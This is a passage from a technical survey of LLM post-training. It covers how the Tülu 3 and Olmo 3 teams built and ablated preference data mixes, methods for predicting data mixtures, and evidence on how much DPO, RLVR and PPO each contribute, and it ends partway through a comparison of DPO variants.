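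The two groups still disagree about what happens above that level, although both trained the same Tülu 3 model. Pan and colleagues found that improving the chosen responses added 7 to 9 points on AlpacaEval. The other group found that training with Qwen 2.5 3B's responses gave a higher score on the same test than training with the more highly rated Tülu 3 responses, 36.1 against 32.8. One possible reason is that Pan and colleagues measured quality with a reward model, which may give high scores to the same features as AlpacaEval's judge does. On their tests of knowledge, precise instructions and maths, improving the chosen responses added only 0.7 to 3.1 points when the gap was large.

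The results on delta learning itself conflict more sharply, and the choice of tests doesn't explain why. Curci and colleagues tested OLMo 2 1B on maths, truthfulness and following precise instructions. On similar tests, the best small-model pairs had improved the Tülu 3 model by 7 to 11 points.

The models that wrote the responses are a more likely cause. In the Qwen 2.5 pairs that matched Tülu 3, the chosen responses were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, so a model couldn't do well just by writing more. The Qwen3 pairs that did badly had a large length difference.

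The strength of the rejected responses may also matter. Three of the five two-model datasets took their rejected responses from models that were already better than OLMo 2 1B, and all three lowered its average, by 0.4 to 0.9 points. The other two took theirs from Qwen3 0.6B and raised its average by 0.5 and 0.7 points. This resembles the failure of 72B over 32B. But the strength of the rejected responses can't be the full explanation, because Qwen2 1.5B made its largest gain on one of the datasets that hurt OLMo 2 1B.

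One experiment that could settle much of this is to train OLMo 2 1B on the Qwen 2.5 pairs that worked for Tülu 3, then repeat the run with the two responses in each pair matched for length and formatting.

Until someone tests this, a developer with a good judge should probably use pairs from two models in addition to judged pairs, as Olmo 3 did. Without a judge, it seems safer to use responses from several models and to take the rejected ones from models weaker than the one being trained.

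A quick check is to train a small classifier to pick the chosen response from length and formatting alone. If it is right much more than half the time, the pairs contain a shortcut. Some of these differences may be legitimate, since a correct solution can need more steps than a wrong one, so the developer should look at which features the classifier relies on before filtering the pairs.

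## How is a preference data mix assembled by ablation?

Developers usually start with a base set of preference pairs, add one source at a time, retrain, and keep the additions that raise the average score or a skill they want. The best-documented case is Tülu 3, from November 2024, which later recipes such as Olmo 3 built on. Its ablations support some broad choices, such as using many different prompts, but the top mixes scored too close together to rank. Olmo 3's developers found that the size of a preference dataset needs tuning, much like a learning rate. Some methods predict a good mix from a few small runs, but their developers have mostly tested them on pretraining and SFT data.

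### How Tülu 3 made its pairs

Lambert and colleagues adapted the pipeline behind UltraFeedback. They drew prompts from the SFT data, parts of the same datasets not used for SFT, and UltraFeedback. They also added constraints to existing prompts. Four models from a pool then answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the responses to determine each preference pair.

The pool had 22 outside models, ranging from Falcon 7B, a weak open model from 2023, to GPT-4o. Because the models varied so much, many pairs had a clear gap in quality. The Olmo 3 team lost that gap when it used mostly strong models.

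Nearly every source went through the same pipeline, so choosing a mix mostly meant choosing prompts.

### What each ablation decided

| What the team compared | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets of increasing size, with a new prompt for every pair | Larger sets scored higher on several tests | Use over 270,000 pairs |
| 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs from the same UltraFeedback prompts | No gain on average | Look for new prompts instead |
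| 100,000 prompts from SFT and 100,000 unused ones from the same datasets | Unused prompts did slightly better | Use both kinds |
| Pairs with and without a response from the model being trained | Including its responses helped | Keep some on-policy pairs |
| Three sets of synthetic "persona" pairs, for precise instructions, maths and code | Only the instruction set helped | Drop the other two |
| Three existing datasets, with their original pairs and with new ones for the same prompts | New pairs did better | Keep UltraFeedback's prompts and replace its pairs |

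The second result makes sense because pairs from the same prompt can be redundant. Four responses to a prompt can form six pairs, so 64,000 prompts yield at most 384,000 pairs. But if a judge has rated response A above B and B above C, pairing A with C adds little. Scores on reading, school maths and chat even fell slightly as the number of repeated prompts grew.

In the last comparison, the team replaced both the responses and the labels in UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. The models available in late 2024 wrote better responses than those available in 2023, so the judge may have contributed little to the improvement. In HelpSteer2, GPT-4o's labels replaced human ones, but the comparison can't show which were better because the two sets of labels were for different responses.

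The persona sets came from prompts that a language model wrote while adopting different personas. The maths and code pairs failed to improve the skills they targeted and slightly lowered the average. Yet removing similar persona data at the SFT stage lowered scores in maths, coding and following precise instructions. A source can evidently be useful for SFT without making useful preference pairs, so a developer should test it separately at each stage.

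For the persona instruction pairs, the team departed from the usual pipeline and started with prompts that had several constraints, each with a response that met them all. GPT-4o then rewrote each prompt to relax one constraint. The response to the rewritten prompt became the rejected one, so the two responses differ in the skill the developer wants to teach. If the original prompt asked for three paragraphs without commas, for example, the rejected response might have three paragraphs with commas.

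The team also tried using code to check whether responses met the constraints in their prompts. It generated more than 66,000 pairs from prompts with added constraints and kept the roughly 26,000 whose chosen response passed. Adding these raised the IFEval score by only one point and slightly lowered the average, so the final mix uses unchecked pairs from such prompts.

### What the mixing experiments can support

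Lambert and colleagues report average scores for the 8B model trained on each of 14 preference mixes, ranging from 60.54 to 62.27. Some of the mixes differ by only one source, so comparing them gives an estimate of what that source added. WildChat, which appears several times below, is a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT.

| Starting mix | Source added | Average before | Average after | Change |
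|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: SFT prompts, and prompts with added constraints | WildChat prompts that contain constraints | 60.87 | 61.59 | +0.72 |
| B: the result of the first row | UltraFeedback prompts | 61.59 | 61.83 | +0.24 |
| B | WildChat prompts not used in SFT | 61.59 | 61.76 | +0.17 |
| B | Daring Anteater, a synthetic dataset from NVIDIA | 61.59 | 61.29 | −0.30 |
| C: B with UltraFeedback prompts | WildChat prompts used in SFT | 61.83 | 62.27 | +0.44 |
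| D: C with WildChat prompts used in SFT | Persona instruction pairs | 62.27 | 61.99 | −0.28 |
| D | WildChat prompts not used in SFT | 62.27 | 61.55 | −0.72 |

The unused WildChat prompts seem to help mix B and hurt mix D. The difference could be an interaction, since D already has other WildChat prompts. It could also be chance, or an effect of size, because the unused prompts add 82,783 pairs to a mix of about 250,000.

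The team doesn't report repeat runs for these mixes. If DPO runs vary as little as the team's 8B SFT runs did, two single runs have to differ by about 0.4 points for the difference to be meaningful. Three of the seven changes clearly exceed that threshold. But if repeat runs of the same mix had a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the scores of 14 equally good mixes would typically span 1.7 points by chance, which is the range the team found. A mix that scored 61.25 appears to have the same sources as the winner, which scored 62.27. If so, the standard deviation may be at least 0.5 points.

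The top five mixes lie within 0.7 points of one another, so their order is weak evidence, and comparing groups of mixes is safer. Three mixes that combined the SFT prompts with just one other new source scored between 60.84 and 60.87. The nine mixes with three or more sources all scored higher, averaging 61.6. Even with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of this 0.8-point difference is about 0.3. The result favours broad mixes, though they were also larger.

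### The mixes the team chose

The final 8B mix matches the one that scored 61.99, slightly below the best average. The team chose it because the persona pairs improved IFEval. When averages are this close, it is reasonable to choose the mix that is better at a skill you care about.

| Source of prompts | Pairs | In 8B mix | In 70B mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT prompts, off-policy responses | 96,911 | Yes | Yes |
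| SFT prompts, one on-policy response | 19,444 | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts with added constraints | 65,530 | Yes | Yes |
| UltraFeedback | 41,635 | Yes | Yes |
| WildChat, used in SFT | 17,207 | Yes | Yes |
| WildChat, containing constraints | 10,792 | Yes | Yes |
| Persona instructions | 19,890 | Yes | No |
| WildChat, not used in SFT | 82,783 | No | Yes |
| Total | | 271,409 | 334,302 |

(Djuhera and colleagues count 272,898 pairs in the version they used.)

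The 70B mix has the same sources as the mix that ranked sixth in the 8B experiments, with a score of 61.55. A developer who tested only the top three or four mixes on the larger model would have missed it. Either the larger model benefits more from new prompts, or the 8B ranking was mostly noise.

The final mixes beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points at 8B and 3.3 at 70B. Lambert and colleagues suggest the gap is wider at 70B because many of UltraFeedback's responses come from models weaker than the 70B model. The final mixes are also several times larger than UltraFeedback, so it would take a comparison at equal size to show how much of the gain comes from better pairs.

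The preference stage had mixed results on tests that the team had not used to make decisions. Each cell gives the score after SFT, then the score after DPO.

| Test | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (development) | 31.5 → 42.0 | 53.7 → 62.3 |
| DeepMind Mathematics (unseen) | 32.3 → 33.0 | 49.7 → 49.4 |
| IFEval (development) | 72.8 → 81.1 | 82.1 → 82.6 |
| New constraints (unseen) | 17.6 → 23.9 | 26.8 → 26.4 |
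| Average of five development tests | 64.9 → 68.3 | 78.1 → 80.5 |
| Average of five unseen tests | 29.9 → 31.9 | 41.0 → 44.4 |

The large gains in competition maths almost disappear on the unseen maths test. The team thinks this is mainly because the models had learned to write answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, even when the test didn't require it. This disrupted both their reasoning and the automatic scoring.

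The 8B model got better at following constraints it had never trained on, which the constraint data in SFT had not achieved. The 70B model, whose mix leaves out the persona pairs, showed no such improvement. The pairs may have taught the 8B model to follow constraints more generally, but the 70B model also started with higher scores, and nobody trained it both with and without the pairs.

### How Olmo 3 tested its sources

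Ettinger and colleagues tested SFT sources for their reasoning model by adding them one at a time to a base of 100,000 examples, kept small to save compute. The third column below leaves out IFEval, which accounts for some of the largest changes.

| Training data | Average of nine tests | Average without IFEval | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 39.2 | 39.6 | 35.4 |
| + Safety | 40.9 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
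| + Aya (many languages) | 41.9 | 42.2 | 30.5 |
| + WildChat and OpenAssistant | 44.2 | 43.6 | 28.7 |
| + Persona instructions | 45.9 | 42.9 | 25.0 |
| + Synthetic 2 (checked reasoning problems) | 47.3 | 46.5 | 39.6 |

Adding Synthetic 2 raised the scores on all nine tests. Every other addition lowered the coding score. Persona instructions ranked second on the full average, but half of their gain came from IFEval, and without that test they ranked below ordinary chat data.

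An experiment like this can show which sources to include but not how much of each to use. Synthetic 2 was the best addition, but it makes up less than 5% of the final SFT data for the 7B reasoning model. The team had used almost all of the roughly 105,000 examples available. One collection of maths problems, which the team could expand by generating many solutions to each problem, makes up a third of the data.

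The same experiments for the model that answers directly show that an average can hide large changes. Adding maths data raised the competition maths score from 6.6 to 14.2 but lowered IFEval from 61.7 to 54.0, so the average over eight tests rose only from 29.0 to 29.3. Adding safety data lowered the average to 27.0. None of the eight tests measured safety, so a developer who chose data by the average would have dropped the safety data, but the team kept about 110,000 safety prompts.

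For preference data, Ettinger and colleagues improved the design. Their baseline was 100,000 pairs drawn almost evenly from all the prompt sources, with WildChat limited to 35%. They then replaced half of these with 50,000 pairs from a single domain, which kept the total fixed.

Increasing the share of code prompts lowered the coding scores, the opposite of what they expected. They concluded that a prompt's subject is a poor guide to what a model learns from a pair, because the model learns from the difference between the responses. If both programs in a pair work, or both fail for the same reason, the model may mostly learn to prefer longer comments.

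They then designed nine candidate mixes by hand, guided by these experiments and their own intuition, and chose the one that scored best. The hand-made mixes beat the even sample, but some of the winner's lead is probably luck, because it was the best of nine attempts against one baseline.

Other open recipes have relied on judgment followed by testing. *SmolLM2* (2025) describes a small model that did well after pretraining but fell behind rival models when its developers fine-tuned it on public datasets, so they built SmolTalk, which combines selected public data with new synthetic sets for conversation, constraints, rewriting and summarizing. In *Fixing It in Post* (2025), a mix called TuluTalk beat both SmolTalk and the Tülu SFT data. Llama models trained on TuluTalk were still ahead after the same kind of DPO stage, so better SFT data can still matter after preference training.

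### Why the number of pairs is a setting

The Tülu 3 experiments suggested that adding more unique prompts keeps helping. But when Ettinger and colleagues trained on increasing numbers of their Qwen3 pairs, scores on open-ended chat and logic puzzles rose only until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more data didn't help or lowered them. Scores on competition maths were still rising when the other two began to fall.

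In a single pass through the data, training on fewer pairs also means making fewer updates, so it is a way of stopping early. With batches of 128, 100,000 pairs give about 780 updates and 260,000 give about 2,030. DPO keeps widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses during training. Early updates teach the model useful differences between them, but later updates can exaggerate those differences, as with the model that learned to turn nearly every word into a heading.

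The best number depends on the learning rate, since smaller updates take longer to go too far. This is why the Olmo 3 team tuned the two together, with these results:

| Model | Pairs | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, reasoning | 150,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 32B, reasoning | 200,000 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 7B, direct answers | 260,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The model that answers directly was trained on far more pairs than the 75,000 to 100,000 at which performance on chat and puzzles had peaked. Its final data also included judged pairs and had length limits, so the earlier peak was only a rough guide to how many pairs to use.

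Ablations that add data are hard to interpret because there is a limit on a mix's useful size. Almost any decent source will seem to help below that limit, since the model needs more training, while even a good source can seem harmful above it. This may be why adding the unused WildChat prompts lowered the score of Tülu 3's best 8B mix. It is safer to compare mixes of the same size, as in the 50,000-pair swaps, and then tune the size of the best one.

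Some developers average several checkpoints instead of choosing one. *EngGPT2* (2026) saved 16 checkpoints from preference training, one every 100 steps, and tried many weighted averages of their parameters, following the example of SmolLM3, an earlier open model. Averaging takes no extra training, but it doesn't always help. When Lambert and colleagues averaged SFT models trained with different seeds, the best combination scored 60.2 at 8B and 72.5 at 70B, compared with 60.1 and 72.6 for the best single runs.

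### Predicting a good mix from a few runs

Once the sources are chosen, the simplest way to set their proportions is to try a few. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) tested 1/5, 1/10 and 1/20 as the ratio of honesty and harmlessness preference data to helpfulness data, and 1/10 usually gave the best average. However, trying three ratios for each of eight sources would mean testing 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations.

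Pretraining teams have better methods for this, such as fitting a formula to many small runs on random mixes. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, studied how to do this well while developing the pretraining mix for Olmo 3. The formula that worked best for them is based on one from earlier research:

$$\hat f(p) = c + k\,\exp\Big(\sum_j t_j\, p_j\Big)$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of source $j$ in the mix, and $\hat f$ is the predicted error on one test. The numbers $c$, $k$ and $t_j$ come from fitting the formula to the small runs. A negative $t_j$ means that more of source $j$ lowers the error.

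Under this formula, using only the best source always gives the lowest predicted error on a single test, but a balanced mix can be best when you average over several tests. Suppose there are two sources, maths with share $p$ and chat with share $1-p$. The predicted error is $e^{-p}$ on a maths test and $e^{-(1-p)}$ on a chat test. Using only maths gives errors of 0.37 and 1, which average 0.68. An even split gives 0.61 on both tests, the lowest average of any split.

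Chen and colleagues found that the number of runs needed grows linearly with the number of sources. Their method uses $3(m+1)$ runs for $m$ sources, so eight sources need 27. The ranking of mixes was similar for models with at least 15 million parameters and models with a billion, with a rank correlation above 0.89, where 1 means the same order. For models with one million parameters, the correlation was only 0.73.

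Developers keep adding and revising datasets, and recalculating the whole mix each time takes many runs, so the researchers kept the relative proportions of the unchanged sources and searched only for the remaining proportions. For example, suppose a mix is 60% web text, 30% code and 10% maths, and a developer adds scientific papers. If the search puts papers at 20%, the others shrink to 48%, 24% and 8%. Over five such updates, this method captured 95% of the improvement from full recalculation with 74% fewer runs.

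These methods are harder to use after pretraining. *FastMix* (2026), which adjusts the mix by gradient descent, points out that post-training has no equivalent of a 10-million-parameter model, because a model that small can't usefully follow instructions. In its SFT experiment, with eight kinds of data, hundreds of runs with billion-parameter models were impractical, so the researchers gave the two rival methods 64 runs each. FastMix did better than both, but its lead might have been smaller if they had had their usual number of runs. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that the best proportions for a small model may not suit a larger one, as the two Tülu 3 mixes also suggest.

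Limited data is another obstacle. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) predicts good pretraining proportions for large models from a few small runs, but assumes that every source is unlimited. Preference sources can be tiny. If the formula set persona instructions at 20% of a 270,000-pair mix, a developer would need 54,000 of those pairs but have only 19,890. Chen and colleagues handle such shortages by limiting how often the mix may repeat each source.

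For preference data, the small differences between mixes may be a bigger problem than the cost of the runs. At up to 80 GPU-hours each, 27 runs of an 8B model would take at most 2,160 GPU-hours, or about $4,300 at $2 an hour. But all 14 Tülu 3 mixes scored within 1.7 points of one another, and if repeat runs vary by half a point, a formula fitted to 27 scores would partly fit noise. It might work better to predict individual skills, which change much more than the average does.

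Keeping the old sources in the same proportions to one another is easier to adopt. A developer adding a new source to a good mix can hold the total number of pairs fixed, try the new source at 5%, 10% and 20% of the mix, and repeat the best of these runs with new seeds. Chen and colleagues found that this kind of shortcut loses the most performance when the new and old sources affect the same tests. It should therefore work better for a new set of code pairs than for another set of general chat pairs, which would affect many of the same tests as the existing data.

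## Which training stages and algorithms matter most?

Preference training, RLVR and even an extra round of SFT have each improved a model in a published ablation, but how much a stage adds depends on the stages around it. In the clearest test, running DPO before RLVR raised a reasoning model's final average by about 2 points. The exact formula of a preference algorithm seems to matter less than its settings and whether the model keeps learning from responses it has just written. An influential 2024 comparison found that the choice of data mattered most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts, though that order partly reflects which options the researchers tried.

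### Scores after each stage

Developers often publish a model's scores after each training stage, but these scores don't show how much each stage contributed to the final result. On AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from Ettinger and colleagues scored 57.6 after SFT, 62.7 after DPO and 64.6 after RLVR. The score rose 5.1 points with DPO and 1.9 with RLVR, but RLVR might have reached 64.6 without DPO, in which case DPO would have added nothing to the finished model.

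A run without DPO can settle this. (The last stage needs no extra run, because leaving it out just gives the checkpoint before it.) The team ran 1,000 steps of RLVR from the SFT checkpoint and another 1,000 from the DPO checkpoint:

| Stages | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | GPQA | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
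| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

These four rows form a full factorial design for DPO and RLVR. On AIME 2025, DPO adds 5.1 points without RLVR but only 1.8 with it, an interaction of −3.3 points, so the gains from the two stages partly overlap. They hardly overlap on the average of ten tests, where DPO adds 2.6 points without RLVR and 2.2 with it.

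Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the SFT start never ended up ahead. It scored 0.2 points higher on logic puzzles and 0.5 higher on precise instructions, but those gaps are within the usual variation between test runs. The size of DPO's benefit is less certain than its direction, because each row is a single run and about a third of the 2.2-point lead comes from GPQA, the noisiest test in the set.

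### Where the benefit of DPO lasts

On tests that RLVR doesn't improve, such as the chat test AlpacaEval, the DPO model often started ahead of the SFT model and stayed ahead. On Omega, a maths test whose training problems were part of the RLVR data, both models finished at about the same level. On AIME 2025, the SFT model nearly caught up because the DPO model had little left to gain, even though RLVR targeted maths.

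This suggests that preference training is most valuable for qualities that the final stage doesn't reward. A developer who cares only about a skill that a program can check has less reason to keep preference training.

The RLVR data differed between the two starting points. For each starting model, the team had removed prompts it already solved in more than five of eight attempts, so more were removed for the DPO model. This difference probably doesn't explain the result, because the SFT model did about equally well with either set of prompts.

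A better explanation may be how often each model produces a correct answer. On AIME problems, the DPO model had a higher pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct, for every K up to 32. Its outputs were less varied, however, which might have left RLVR with fewer distinct responses to learn from. A higher pass@K helps because RLVR provides no learning signal when every response in a group is wrong. If it samples eight responses to a hard problem, a model that solves the problem 1% of the time will produce a correct response in only 8% of groups, compared with 57% for a model that solves it 10% of the time.

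It's less clear what would happen in a much longer run. The team extended RLVR on its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 750 steps to 2,300, and stopped because it ran out of compute, with scores still rising. AIME 2025 rose from 72.5 to 78.1, and a test of unfamiliar constraints rose from 47.6 to 68.1. But AlpacaEval, which had risen from 69.1 after SFT to 78.6 after DPO, fell to 74.2 after the first 750 steps and was back to 69.1 by the end. So the chat gains from preference training can disappear during a long RLVR run. That run started from the DPO checkpoint, and without a matching run from the SFT checkpoint, nobody can say whether DPO still made a difference by the end.

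### When a worse checkpoint becomes a better model

A developer who judges a stage by the scores right after it can also pick the wrong checkpoint. For the Olmo 3 model that answers directly, filtering the chat pairs by length lowered some maths scores after DPO, but the resulting, more concise model was better after RLVR. Its scores on most tests also rose more steadily, while runs from the wordier checkpoint, which had scored higher after DPO, showed earlier signs of instability or decline.

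Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the length limit during RLVR is responsible. The 7-billion-parameter model could write at most about 8,000 tokens per response. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer presumably earns no reward, even if its reasoning is good, so a concise model can do more within the limit.

This is a conjecture, and another of their results may count against it, since doubling the limit to 16,000 tokens hardly changed test scores. That would be good evidence against the explanation if those runs had started from the wordy checkpoint, but a model that is already concise would have little use for the extra tokens. Running RLVR on the wordy checkpoint with both limits would test the explanation directly.

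The team took two DPO checkpoints into RLVR, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but gave better answers in informal trials. Keeping only the highest-scoring checkpoint after each stage would have discarded the concise model.

Carrying several candidates forward takes a lot of compute, though. One pass through the RLVR data for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model occupied five machines for a week, even after large improvements to the software. With eight GPUs per machine, that is about 6,700 GPU-hours, more than 80 times as many as the 8B DPO run for Tülu 3 used. The team therefore couldn't ablate every part of this stage. It tested datasets one at a time in runs of 500 to 1,000 steps, tried changes to the algorithm on maths alone, and only occasionally ran the whole mix.

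A higher reward during training doesn't necessarily mean better test results. Runs on a single kind of task earned higher rewards than runs on the full mix, but they didn't do better on tests. Training only on precise instructions raised the IFEval score but lowered the AlpacaEval score. The mixed run reached a similar IFEval score and kept its AlpacaEval score high.

### Recipes that skip or add a stage

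Most open reasoning models use fewer training stages than Olmo 3. OpenThoughts3 and s1 used only SFT, and SmolLM3 used SFT and DPO without reinforcement learning. A recipe can therefore work without some stages, but we can't tell from comparing these models how much a skipped stage would have added, because their data and starting models also differ.

Ettinger and colleagues also trained a version of Olmo 3 with RLVR straight after pretraining, without SFT or DPO. Its maths scores came close to those of DAPO, an earlier project that started from a 32-billion-parameter model and trained for about ten times as many steps. When the team repeated the training with random rewards as a negative control, scores stayed flat or fell, so the gains came from the real rewards rather than from the model having already seen the test questions.

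Adding a stage can help too. The Olmo 3 model that answers directly goes through the reasoning model's SFT stage before SFT on direct answers. In an experiment with a development version, this extra stage raised the average score on ten tests from 44.5 to 47.8. The competition maths score rose from 60.3 to 65.9, while the AlpacaEval score hardly changed and the model's answers stayed short. The reasoning data contains more than two million examples, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning data from the effect of more training. A comparison with a model given an equal amount of extra SFT on direct answers would separate the two.

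The same stage can also help much more in one recipe than in another. In Tülu 3, RLVR raised the average by 0.4 points at 8B and by 0.1 at 70B. A year later, RLVR raised the direct-answer Olmo 3 model's AIME 2025 score from 20.4 to 32.5 at 7B and from 23.3 to 57.9 at 32B. Tülu 3 used about 30,000 prompts for this stage and cut responses off at 2,048 tokens. Olmo 3 used about 172,000 prompts, allowed much longer responses and had a newer algorithm. The small average gains in Tülu 3 were therefore not a good reason to drop RLVR from later recipes.

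### The 2024 order of importance

Ivison and colleagues made the best-known attempt to rank the parts of preference training. They concluded that preference data matters most, followed by the algorithm, the quality of the reward model, and then the prompts used during PPO. The table shows the kind of difference each part made to the average over six categories.

| What changed | Options compared | Average |
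|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Worst and best of 14 datasets, with DPO | 51.5 and 61.0 |
| Algorithm | DPO and PPO on UltraFeedback | 61.0 and 62.2 |
| Reward model | 13 billion and 70 billion parameters | 62.2 and 62.8 |
| Prompts for PPO | UltraFeedback's, and a mix with more maths and code | 62.8 and 62.4 |

The ranking depends on how good the alternatives are. Data ranks far ahead partly because the 14 datasets included the Chatbot Arena votes, which badly damaged safety. Choosing the better of UltraFeedback's two ways of scoring responses would gain only 0.7 points, less than switching to PPO.

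When trained on the same preference pairs, PPO beat DPO on all five datasets tested, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. PPO scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. Models trained with PPO were much more likely to work through a problem step by step, which may explain part of the gain in reasoning.

PPO scored an average of 2.3 points higher than DPO on safety, but this lead comes from the Chatbot Arena votes, where PPO reduced safety less than DPO did. On the other four datasets, PPO was 0.2 points worse on average.

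More surprisingly, a reward model that did much better when tested directly made little difference to PPO. In the direct test, Ivison and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This raised scores over the SFT model by 5.8 points with the 13-billion-parameter reward model and by 10.3 with the 70-billion-parameter one. When they used the two reward models for PPO, the larger one added only 0.6 points to the final average, and a 5-point rise on school maths problems accounts for about 0.4 of that.

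Another reward model, trained on a broader mix of data, scored 79.8 on RewardBench, up from 61.0, but the language model trained with it using PPO averaged 61.6, down from 62.2. The usual tests of reward models are therefore a poor guide to results after PPO, and a developer has to test a reward model by training a language model with it.

Targeted prompts helped when the goal was to improve one skill. PPO needs no labels for its prompts, so a developer can choose ones that exercise that skill. With prompts from the training set of a school maths test and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the score on that test rose from 46% to as much as 62%. Maths prompts raised the score less with weaker reward models, presumably because their ratings were less accurate on unfamiliar problems. When the goal was all-round performance, adding maths and code prompts lowered the average score by 0.3 to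 0.7 points with all four reward models.

The researchers then repeated the recipe on Llama 3 8B with the same settings:

| Training after SFT | Average | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 58.6 |
| DPO | 64.1 | 56.2 |
| PPO, 8-billion-parameter reward model | 64.9 | 57.0 |
| PPO, 70-billion-parameter reward model | 65.8 | 60.8 |
| The same, with more maths and code prompts | 58.9 | 40.6 |

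According to a remark in the paper's text, DPO did better than PPO on this model, but PPO scored higher. The scores also contradict the ranking of which parts matter most, because the choice of prompts, supposedly the least important part, lowered the average by 6.9 points, more than any other change in the table. The settings came from experiments with an older model, so this may have been a failed run rather than a real effect of the prompts, but in either case a part that usually makes little difference can still ruin a model.

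### PPO's lead can disappear

The Tülu 3 team found no such advantage for PPO. The UltraFeedback experiment that showed how much settings matter for length-normalized DPO also tested plain DPO, PPO and SimPO. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model, divides each response's log-probability by its length, and sets a minimum margin between the two responses.

| Algorithm | Settings tried | Average |
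|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 to 52.9 |
| DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 to 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

The four algorithms' best scores differ by at most 4.4 points, less than half the range across the length-normalized DPO runs. The winning algorithm also had the most attempts. Plain DPO was tried only once, with three passes through the data. Cutting three passes to one raised length-normalized DPO from 53.4 to 57.3 at the same β and learning rate, so plain DPO might have improved with fewer passes too. The experiment is a reasonable way to find a good configuration, but it is weak evidence about which algorithm is best.

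Later, the team compared PPO and DPO on the same preference mix. PPO's average was slightly lower, and it took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO. That is 14 times as much machine time, not counting the training of the reward model. The team trained that reward model only once and didn't try to improve it, so more work might have put PPO ahead. But a developer could try 14 DPO configurations with the same compute, and the table above suggests that this could improve results a lot.

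The team kept PPO for the RLVR stage. When it added a reward model's scores to the rewards from the verification program, results were noisier and maths scores were worse.

### When theory predicts a difference

DPO's derivation seems to promise the same result as training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning (RLHF, for short). Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, explain why the two can still come apart. The derivation assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward and that the language model can represent the best possible behaviour. They worked out what happens with unlimited data when either assumption fails:

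| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Language model can represent the best behaviour | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Language model can't | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

If the reward model is too weak, RLHF loses information when it trains that model, a step DPO skips. If the language model is too weak instead, RLHF still learns the true reward and then finds the best model available, while DPO may settle on a worse one. Even generating new responses during DPO can't always fix this.

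They argue that the language model is usually the weaker part, because it has a harder thing to learn. A reward model only has to judge a finished response. A language model has to choose each token, so it must know how a response is likely to turn out. The value of a token $y_t$ in the middle of a response is

$$q^*(y_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\, e^{q^*(s)/\beta}$$

where $s$ is the next token, drawn from the reference model, and for the last token $q^*$ is simply the reward.

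Suppose a response has two tokens, a correct ending gets a reward of 1, any other ending gets 0, and β is 1. If the response begins with A, the reference model ends it correctly 90% of the time, so A's value is $\log(0.9e + 0.1)$, or 0.93. If it begins with B, the reference model ends it correctly 10% of the time, so B's value is 0.16. The reward model only needs to recognize a correct ending, but the language model also has to learn that A's value is 0.78 higher than B's, a difference that depends on the reference model's probabilities as well as on the reward.

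The same complication can make DPO need more data. Suppose preferences depend on only $k$ of a response's $d$ features. For a simple case with two-token responses, Shi and colleagues proved that a reward model's error can shrink like $k\log d/n$ with $n$ preference pairs, while DPO's shrinks like $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, and ignoring constants, $k\log d/n$ is about 14 times smaller than $d/n$.

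In practice the advantage may be smaller. The bound applies to an estimator that is hard to compute because it searches exactly for the few relevant features. The efficient alternative has a weaker guarantee, $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is worse than $d/n$ for large datasets.

Experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, agreed with the predictions. RLHF beat DPO that generated new responses during training when the researchers froze half of the language model's layers, but lost to it when they trained only the reward model's last layers. Separately, with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, ordinary reward training predicted preferences better than DPO did, and the gap was larger with fewer pairs.

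The theory explains why a stronger reward model widened PPO's lead on Llama 3. It also suggests that PPO may have done less well in Tülu 3 because nobody had tuned the reward model. The theory is harder to use for planning, because developers can't directly check which of the four cases applies.

### Do newer versions of DPO help?

Researchers have published dozens of DPO variants, most with evidence that they beat the original. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared 20 versions in the same software, using each to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with five seeds. The training pairs came from the model's own answers to school maths problems.

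None of the 19 variants beat plain DPO by a statistically significant margin. Because so many comparisons make a false positive more likely, Li required a p-value below about 0.0026 instead of the usual 0.05. The top variant scored 53.9% and DPO 49.8%, with a p-value of 0.013. Given the variation between seeds, a variant would have needed a lead of roughly 6 points to reach significance. The study is good evidence against large improvements, but a variant could be 2 or 3 points better without being detected.

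The one significant difference was that SimPO did much worse, at 38.2%. Its settings may be to blame. SimPO's loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

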